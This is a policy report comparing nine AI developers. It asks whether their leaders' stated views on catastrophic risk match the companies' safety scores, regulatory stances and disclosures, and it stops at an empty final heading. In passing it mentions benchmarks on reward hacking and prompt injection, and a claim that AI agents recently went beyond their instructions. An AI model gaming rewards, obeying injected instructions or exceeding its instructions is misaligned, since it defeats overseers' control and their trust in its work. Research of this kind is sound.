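# Do AI Leaders' Beliefs About Catastrophic Risk Predict Their Companies' Safety Investment?

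## The developers compared and the question asked

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the general-purpose models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of their leaders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, some have played down the idea, and a few have said almost nothing. In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or comparable harm. Existential risk is its extreme form, in which humanity dies out or never recovers.

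Some AI companies describe the risk in similar terms. In October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), quotes its warning that, without responsible development, sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". The prospectus lists dangers including cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and the unintended results of giving AI systems too much autonomy, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But a prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone believes, because securities law encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong.

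This report asks whether leaders' beliefs are reflected in what their companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, periodically has an expert panel grade AI developers. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic 2.66 and the French company Mistral 0.33, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Those two companies also differ in size, customers, home country and the strength of their models, so we can't infer much about the role of belief from the gap alone.

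### The nine developers

The Institute graded nine developers, which it chose mainly by capability. It started from the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of models, as of April 11, 2026. It then considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research.

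Selecting developers by capability leaves out anyone who feared AI enough to refuse to build it. Every worried leader in the sample has decided to compete anyway, so the comparison is only among AI builders with different levels of worry.

In the table's last column, a flagship model is the most capable model a developer offers at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, which rules out several safety measures available to a company that runs its models on its own servers.

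| Developer | Home country | Owner or parent | Main source of income | Open-weight flagship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Independent public benefit corporation | Business customers of Claude | No |
| OpenAI | US | Private company under a nonprofit foundation; Microsoft is a large shareholder | ChatGPT subscriptions and business customers | No |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a US parent | Alphabet | Alphabet's advertising and cloud services | No |
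| Meta | US | Publicly traded; Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote | Advertising | Mixed: closed flagship, some open models |
| Z.ai | China | Publicly traded in Hong Kong | Model access and installations for businesses | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Alibaba Group | Cloud services | Mixed: top models closed, many others open |
| xAI | US | SpaceX | SpaceX's satellite, launch and computing businesses | No |
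| DeepSeek | China | Private, with roots in the hedge fund High-Flyer | Founder's backing and paid model access | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Private; investors include the chip-equipment maker ASML | Contracts with businesses and governments | Mostly |

Some of the developers compared are financially connected. xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and the Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms that run into 2029. Part of the income supporting xAI therefore depends on how well Anthropic does.

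Open weights are also a poor guide to how open a company is in other respects. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covers the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much developers disclose about their models. DeepSeek and Meta were among the open-weight developers with low scores.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

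The hypothesis is that leaders who doubt catastrophic risk will spend less on preventing it. A chief executive influences how many researchers work on safety, how long a launch waits for testing and which teams get scarce chips. Someone who sees a real chance of mass death should be willing to give up more revenue to reduce it than someone who considers the idea science fiction. Hiring probably adds to the effect, since researchers who worry about catastrophe prefer to work for people who share that worry.

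To test this, we sort leaders, meaning chief executives, founders and chief scientists, into three groups. Risk-concerned leaders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Skeptical leaders have publicly dismissed or played down that risk. Leaders who have said nothing about the risk count as silent, not skeptical.

This reasoning can fail at more than one step. Leaders' statements may not reflect their beliefs, because talk of danger can also attract recruits, impress regulators or advertise how powerful a product is. The Future of Life Institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leadership's reassuring messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That finding is more about promises than beliefs about catastrophe, but it is a reason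 not to take statements of either at face value.

A sincere leader may also lack the power to act on their beliefs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the stockholder vote on most matters, while a trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. If leaders' beliefs affect safety investment at any developer, they should do so at Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, by contrast, runs Google DeepMind inside Alphabet, so his ability to act on his views depends on a parent company with its own priorities.

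Four things besides leaders' beliefs could explain a company's safety investment. One is its business model. Axios credits Anthropic's commercial lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Large firms do not want a model that leaks their data or sabotages their code, so a company that sells to them would plausibly invest a good deal in safety whatever its founders thought about extinction. An advertising business or a developer that gives its weights away has weaker commercial reasons to do so.

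Size is another candidate. Safety teams and large test programmes cost money, and Meta, which according to the Cyprus Mail aims to raise up to $95 billion in new equity, can afford them far more easily than Mistral can. But revenue is a poor guide to Anthropic's early years. It took in $41 million in 2023, by the figures in AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), and published its first safety framework that same year. (Investors had already promised it billions, so it was hardly poor.)

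Jurisdiction may also explain some of the differences between developers. The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models, and China combines binding rules with technical standards and policy guidance. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese developers largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the developers' own safety leadership. Mistral does not fit this explanation well, because it came last in the Index despite being based in the EU, which the Institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation.

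The capability of a developer's models may matter more than any of these. A developer has little to guard against while its models are too weak to do much damage, but has to address the risks once they are strong. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, and the order would have been binding whatever the company's chief executive believed about catastrophic risk.

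These explanations overlap heavily. DeepSeek is Chinese, open-weight and was outside the top ten when the Institute made its selection, so its jurisdiction, business model and capability explain its low grade equally well. With nine companies and five candidate explanations, no statistical test will separate them. The useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations imply different results. For example, xAI failed the July 2026 grading even though its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade. Changes inside a single company are also useful because much else about the company stays the same.

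### Inputs, procedures and results

Safety investment is the staff, money, computing power and binding procedures that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its models. Measured safety investment is the part that outsiders can observe or score. The hypothesis is about safety investment as a whole, but nearly all the evidence is about the measured part.

Inputs are the researchers, budget and chips a developer devotes to safety. They match the hypothesis most closely but are the hardest to see from outside the company.

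Procedures are the rules and tests a developer follows. The main document is the safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what level of capability triggers action, and what the developer then does. Many frameworks stem from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish them.

The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do things that would make serious harm easier, such as breaking into computer systems, copying itself to other machines or running influence campaigns. Testers have to push for the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, because otherwise the model will look safer than it is. A human uplift trial goes further. This controlled experiment measures how much access to the model increases people's ability to cause real-world harm, typically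 by comparing people with and without access. Some developers also let outsiders test a model before release.

Procedures vary greatly in cost. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* explains that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports. The Center, a nonprofit, thought these commitments went little further than what leading developers had already promised. Five of the nine developers, or their parent companies, signed, so a signature is weak evidence of which of them takes catastrophe seriously.

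Results are how the models behave and what goes wrong after release. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan. One covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection better than any others, while the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly on reward hacking. A single company's results therefore depend on the model and the test.

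A developer can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute noted that it performed better on benchmarks than expected. xAI has published a framework, but the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team behind it and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and such agreements discourage whistleblowers.

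Differences in model capability also make the results harder to interpret. A weak model can pass a bioweapons test even if its developer spent nothing on safety. Developers of strong, popular models will have more incidents because more people use the models for more consequential work, and the models can do more damage when they misbehave. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomy can lead to. Neither those incidents nor a clean record would prove how much a developer had invested in safety.

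### Why no audited figure exists

No one has been able to look up what each company spends on safety, which would be the most direct way to answer the question. Anthropic's filing comes closest, and according to AI Central it was the first to disclose a frontier developer's finances. OpenAI remains private and has postponed its own share sale to 2027. At Meta, Alphabet and Alibaba, AI safety is a very small part of a much larger business.

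Published accounts do not show how much a company spends on safety, because no accounting standard defines safety spending. Any figure a company gave would reflect its own definition, and an auditor would have nothing to check it against. Companies report research and development as an expense without having to say whether the research made a model safer or more saleable, and often it did both. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it less likely to help a terrorist and also makes it a better product. Spending on computing power is hard to divide for the same reason. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but a total like this does not separate the chips that trained a model from the chips that tested it for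 dangerous abilities.

Some of the largest costs would not appear as spending. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The cost of such a delay is lost revenue, which is not listed in expense tables.

Companies also shape what they disclose to suit the audience, which can give them reason to understate their commitment to safety as well as to exaggerate it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic, writing for investors, played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the S-1, the best financial document in the field, understates what we want to measure.

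Outsiders therefore rely on what developers publish, so every measure they use reflects both what a company does and what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It gives the example that developers rarely reveal their spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit for the spending.

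Disclosure can also change while practice stays the same. Exame reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, although new indicators and newly added companies account for an unknown part of the fall.

The Institute also sent the nine developers a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Not answering hurt the scores of the other four in two ways, because the panel had less evidence to credit and answering the survey is itself one of the Index's 37 indicators.

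Another of the 37 indicators is a more direct problem for testing the hypothesis because it measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk. The Index therefore partly rewards the belief whose effects we want to test. The distortion is probably small. The indicator is one of ten in one of six equally weighted domains, so it would make up about a sixtieth of the overall grade if reviewers weighted indicators evenly, though they could choose other weights.

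## What the companies' leaders have said about catastrophic risk

Sorting leaders into risk-concerned, skeptical and silent groups requires rules clear enough that two people would usually put the same leader in the same group. Splitting the risk-concerned group in two also helps, because some of these leaders' companies support regulation and others fight it.

This report classes leaders who call the risk remote or a distraction as "dismissive" and those who have not addressed it as "silent." Leaders who express concern are "concerned with costly support" if their company has put its own name or money behind binding rules for AI developers and has put less effort into fighting other such rules. Otherwise, they are "concerned in words." When a leader's statements conflict, the report uses the most recent clear one.

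In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depend on rival companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that everyone can verify. They don't count as support that involves a sacrifice, because a company gives up nothing by making such an offer until the others accept it.

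A company's own safety measures don't count as evidence of its leaders' beliefs either. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, saying that the model did not meet its safety standards. The cancellation was presumably expensive, but it is the kind of behaviour the hypothesis is supposed to predict, so using it as evidence of belief would assume the link we are trying to test.

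### Leaders who have warned of catastrophe

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given some of the most specific warnings. He told Congress in 2023 that AI could make it possible to create bioweapons within two to three years. In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. That September he told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales spécialisées*.

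He is also the only one of the nine leaders who clearly meets the rule for costly support. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and Illinois' SB 315, which requires independent audits. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

Someone could reasonably put Amodei a class lower. The donation was about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic was already the most transparent of the nine developers by the Institute's grades, so a transparency law probably burdens it less than its rivals. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim asks why Amodei's policy proposals are so timid if he believes that extreme danger is close. Hashim thinks this mismatch makes the warnings easy to dismiss as hype.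 Even so, none of the other eight companies has a comparable record of supporting regulation.

Sam Altman of OpenAI now speaks about AI with much less alarm than he once did. In 2015 he said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would feel "impressive but manageable". At a summit in India in 2026 he argued that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which implies building the most dangerous system before knowing how to govern it.

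OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed, and the Institute's evidence is mostly negative. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing and outside audits in 2023, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill requiring third-party evaluations, and supported a national law that would override state laws. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against mandatory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. In 2026 the company endorsed SB 315, and a coder who gave most weight to that endorsement would move Altman up a class.

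Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compared AI to nuclear energy in 2025 and said it "could also be terribly destructive". In another interview that year, he said it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. Google DeepMind nonetheless opposed SB 1047, and trade groups linked to Google fought SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He told senators in 2023 that there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. In 2026 he repeated the warning to jurors during his court case against Altman.

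Moving Musk up a class is easier to justify than moving Altman up. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all opposed it and Amodei's support was cautious. But he did so in a post on X, and xAI took no public position on SB 53, SB 315 or the RAISE Act.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Two co-founders of xAI signed it too, but Musk is not among the signatories the Institute lists.

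### Meta and Mistral

Much of Meta's reputation for skepticism comes from Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until November 2025. The Future of Life Institute wrote that he and Mark Zuckerberg expressed "the strongest counter narrative to AI existential risk concerns among major companies". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the debate to a moral panic.

"Dismissive" is a slightly harsh label for Zuckerberg, who plays down loss of control but does not deny that AI could help to kill many people. In a 2024 interview, he classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on the risks it could see today. But he also thought it made sense to worry about bioweapons, and he said he stayed up at night worrying that an untrustworthy government or company might get a very strong AI.

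Before joining Meta, where he now leads the superintelligence laboratory, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a 2025 paper warning that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure. Since joining, he has also argued for caution on commercial grounds, saying that people won't trust Meta with an AI that knows them intimately unless it behaves responsibly.

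Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, is the clearest skeptic in the sample, and the Institute's reviewers found Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies. Fortune (2024) reported that he attributed other technology leaders' talk of AI surpassing humans to a "very religious" fascination. In another early interview, he called the discussion of existential risk "ill defined" and said it had little scientific support. When a French radio station asked him in October 2026 about the theory that AI could destroy humanity, he replied "ça ne veut rien dire" (that doesn't mean anything), according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*.

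Mensch gave reasons in the same interview, which ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA y prevé cambios* (2026) also covers. AI agents had recently gone beyond their instructions, which he attributed to poor design and supervision rather than any ability to act independently of their developers. He said AI is still software that its operators can switch off. He worries more that two or three companies will control a technology that produces much of the world's economic growth.

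The argument about switching AI off fits his own company poorly. Journal du Net reports that Mistral planned to publish the weights of its new model, Large 4, on October 26. Once the weights were published, Mistral would not be able to turn off the copies that other people run.

Mensch accepts that AI can be dangerous. He told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate cyberattacks, and that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. Constantin also quotes him as saying that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". But he rejects the prospect of mass death or permanent loss of control, the harms that define catastrophic risk in this report. He isn't especially hostile to regulation, either.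 In 2025 he called the state of EU regulation workable and said it wasn't Europe's biggest problem.

### The Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute recorded no skeptical statements from the leaders of the three Chinese developers, so this section does not group them with the skeptics, even though none of the three companies has published a safety framework.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and the Institute found that he does not discuss extreme risks. He may not be free to do so. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference that AI could be dangerous for society, but he spoke mostly about job losses, and he doesn't control the company.

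Z.ai's leaders have spoken about extreme risks, although its corporate communications don't mention them. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He was the only chief executive among the nine developers to sign. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Zhang and Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, have also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

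Zhang counts as concerned in words, because he signed as an individual and Z.ai has not campaigned for any binding limit on frontier models. Someone who thinks a chief executive takes a risk by calling for a ban on what his industry is racing to build would rate him higher. The Institute counts the signature in his favour, but it organised the statement, so it is not a neutral judge of the statement's importance. Z.ai has also signed the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek and Alibaba have not. Mistral signed them too, so signing is weak evidence of belief.

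The Institute says that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss catastrophic risk in public, and it quotes nothing from Eddie Wu, the group's chief executive. The classification of Wu and Liang as silent is provisional, because the evidence ends on June 3, 2026, and either man may have said something in a Chinese interview that the Institute missed.

The Institute criticises all three companies for "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety to the government. It also cautions that Chinese developers may make few voluntary commitments because their regulators have different expectations. DeepSeek, for example, helped to draft a national standard on the security of generative AI, though the standard doesn't mention frontier risks. This deference is evidence about a company's relations with Beijing, but we can't infer much from it about what the founder believes.

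### Who counts as the leader

For each developer, we code the statements of the person with the most say over its budget and launches, usually the chief executive. A chief scientist can shape the research and attract recruits but usually can't overrule the person who funds it. At Meta, for instance, we code Zuckerberg because he controls the shareholder vote, though LeCun was the better-known skeptic. At Z.ai the choice makes no difference, because Zhang and Tang have said similar things.

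Google DeepMind is the hardest company to code because Hassabis directs the laboratory, while Google's management has more influence over lobbying and the overall budget. The Institute concludes that DeepMind's leadership regularly discusses extreme risks and Google's does not. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out." In 2026 he discussed the digital divide and changes to the workforce. We code Hassabis because most of the available measures concern the laboratory's own models and research, but Pichai is a reasonable alternative.

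The choice of leader affects the result. If Pichai counts as the leader, the third-placed developer in the July 2026 Index has a leader who says nothing about catastrophe, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Choosing Wang at Meta gives the fourth-placed developer a leader who is concerned about risk, which supports it. Anyone who picked the leaders after seeing the grades could push the result either way, so the rule for choosing them has to stay fixed throughout the comparison.

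### Why statements are noisy evidence of belief

Besides attracting recruits and impressing regulators, warnings of catastrophe may help keep competitors out. Mensch argues that companies that have spent heavily on their models want less competition, so they have an interest in calling the technology too dangerous for anyone else to deploy. Constantin quotes a similar accusation from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in his advice to technology companies: "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic."

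OpenAI and Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047 and have resisted much of the other regulation proposed since 2023, which is hard to explain if their leaders' warnings were mainly a way to obtain regulation that shuts out competitors. That motive is plausible, and it fits Anthropic better, although a person can be sincerely frightened and still benefit from the rules they ask for.

Skeptics also have commercial interests. When Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Mensch answered "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. TecnoAndroid attributes the reply to Mistral's competitive position, arguing that leading companies can safely recommend caution while those behind lose ground with every month of delay. Mistral had also just announced that it was raising €3 billion, partly to buy more computing power, so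 it would have been awkward for Mensch to tell those investors that competing in AI was too dangerous.

Governments also put pressure on what leaders say. Beijing's restrictions on DeepSeek are the obvious example, but leaders of American companies also risk annoying officials when they sound alarmed about AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has complained of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering, and several of the nine developers want defence contracts. Musk had a different incentive when he warned the jurors about AI, because he was in court against a competitor.

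Random distortions would mainly make a real link between belief and safety investment harder to see, but some of these are not random, which is a bigger problem. Mistral is small, behind the leading AI companies and committed to open weights. This gives Mensch a reason to dismiss catastrophic risk and leaves his company with less money and fewer technical means to prevent a catastrophe. Skeptical statements and low safety investment would then occur together even if belief had no effect on investment.

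### The Index's coding and the final classification

The Future of Life Institute's indicator Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement covers whether leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk, raise the subject themselves and support what they say with evidence. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they speak. The indicator includes official blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but excludes technical papers, model cards and safety frameworks because other indicators cover them. That exclusion is useful here because it helps separate what leaders say from what their companies do.

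This indicator has no published score because the panel graded only whole domains, but there is a short written assessment of each developer. The Institute says that Anthropic and its leaders have historically been among the most consistent and proactive in communicating extreme risks, and that OpenAI's leaders discuss them sometimes. It says that leaders at xAI and Z.ai have raised the subject, but that their companies' corporate communications don't.

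These assessments match our classifications for eight of the nine developers. The exception is Meta, where the Institute sees more emphasis on catastrophic risk since the 2025 leadership change. Part of the Institute's evidence is Meta's updated safety framework, which shouldn't count here under the Institute's own definition.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks because most of the statements above, though not Mensch's, come from evidence the Institute collected, and two coders who read the same file ought to agree. The indicator also favours leaders who talk a lot over equally worried ones who seldom give interviews.

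Amodei is the only leader in the class for costly support, so comparing that class with the others would only compare Anthropic with everyone else. It makes more sense to compare the five concerned leaders with the two dismissive ones and keep the two silent leaders separate. The table's last column gives the class that a second coder could most reasonably choose instead.

| Developer | Leader coded | Main evidence | Class | Plausible alternative |
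|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Put the chance of catastrophe at about 25% (2026); company backed SB 53 and SB 315 | Concerned with costly support | Concerned in words, because the support was cheap |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | "Lights out for all of us" (2023); calmer since 2025 | Concerned in words | Concerned with costly support, for endorsing SB 315 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | AI "could also be terribly destructive" (2025) | Concerned in words | Silent, if Pichai is the leader |
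| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | "Longer-term theoretical risks" (2024) | Dismissive | Concerned in words, if Wang is the leader |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | Signed the call for a ban on superintelligence (2025) | Concerned in words | Concerned with costly support, if the signature was costly |
| Alibaba Cloud | Eddie Wu | No statement recorded up to June 2026 | Silent | Unknown |
| xAI | Elon Musk | "Biggest existential threat" (2014); repeated in court (2026) | Concerned in words | Concerned with costly support, for backing SB 1047 |
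| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | No statement recorded up to June 2026; state limits on media contact | Silent | Unknown |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | "Very religious" fascination (2024); "ça ne veut rien dire" (2026) | Dismissive | None |

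## The AI Safety Index and other scorecards

People who compare AI companies on safety usually cite the AI Safety Index, because it covers practices ranging from pre-release testing to whistleblower protection and gives each company a single score. That score is the average of seven people's judgements, and how they reached those judgements affects which gaps between companies are large enough to be evidence about leaders' beliefs.

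### How reviewers arrive at a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather the evidence. For the July 2026 edition, they collected model documentation, research papers, company policies, interviews, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, 2026. In April they also emailed each developer a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. They sorted the material into 37 indicators across six domains.

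| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws in the flagship model |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk |
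| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblower protection |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reports, leaders' statements and lobbying |

Seven experts in machine learning and governance then graded the companies. Each took the domains closest to their expertise and gave every developer one letter grade per domain. They graded against absolute standards rather than ranking the companies against each other. An A in Governance and Accountability, for instance, requires clear and enforceable accountability at every level, while an F means the company has no credible system. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then took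 an unweighted average of the six domains.

The domains count equally toward the overall grade but contain different numbers of indicators, so an indicator's weight depends on its domain. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each one in Safety Frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall grade, 2.5 times as much as each one in Information Sharing. But reviewers could choose other weights, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much any indicator contributed or how much the reviewers disagreed.

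The letters are less informative than the scores because the Institute seems to round down. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. (One passage in the July report still lists it as a C+.) Everything below 0.7 is an F, so xAI's 0.65 and Mistral's 0.33 are both Fs.

The evidence was also becoming dated by the time the grades were published. For example, reviewers assessed DeepSeek on its V3.2 model, and the company released V4 after the Institute had chosen its sample. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

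### Scores in four editions

The Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index four times. In early December 2026, its home page still listed the summer 2026 edition. Z.ai appeared in the first two editions under its former name, Zhipu AI.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
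| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has come first every time, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the next two places in one order or the other. All three have risk-concerned leaders, but so do Z.ai and xAI. Those two came fifth and seventh in July 2026, behind Meta, whose leader is classed as dismissive.

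On average, the five developers with concerned leaders scored 1.70 in July 2026, the two with dismissive leaders (Meta and Mistral) 0.83 and the two with silent leaders 0.67. The difference between the concerned and dismissive groups is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it could easily arise by chance. The seven developers in those groups form 21 possible pairs, and four of those pairs have an average score no higher than that of Meta and Mistral.

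### The 2026 domain grades

| Developer | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
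| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Only some of these domains bear on catastrophic risk. Current Harms, for example, includes watermarks and chatbots' effects on children, which a leader could take very seriously while dismissing the risk of extinction. Its ranking of companies also differs most from the overall ranking, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both score higher than Meta in it.

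Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety are more relevant to the hypothesis. If we average only those three letter grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta keep the first four places. xAI rises to fifth with 0.57, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud at 0.23, and DeepSeek and Mistral both get zero. This ranking fits the hypothesis slightly better, because xAI has published a framework and done some dangerous-capability testing, but Meta is still well ahead of both xAI and Z.ai.

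Existential Safety should be the most relevant domain, but its grades barely distinguish the companies. No company scored above a D+, although the report's summary lists the highest grade as a C-. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, and graded them above the others mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. The F given to six developers could hide considerable differences in how much they do.

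A developer's Safety Frameworks grade can rise even as its commitments become less binding. Anthropic's went from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally between the two editions. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the weakened commitments at Anthropic and its main rivals as the chief news of the July edition, yet the top three companies' scores barely moved. Reviewers also credited Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and thresholds, which probably made up for the weaker commitment.

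### DeepSeek's scores and the size of the noise

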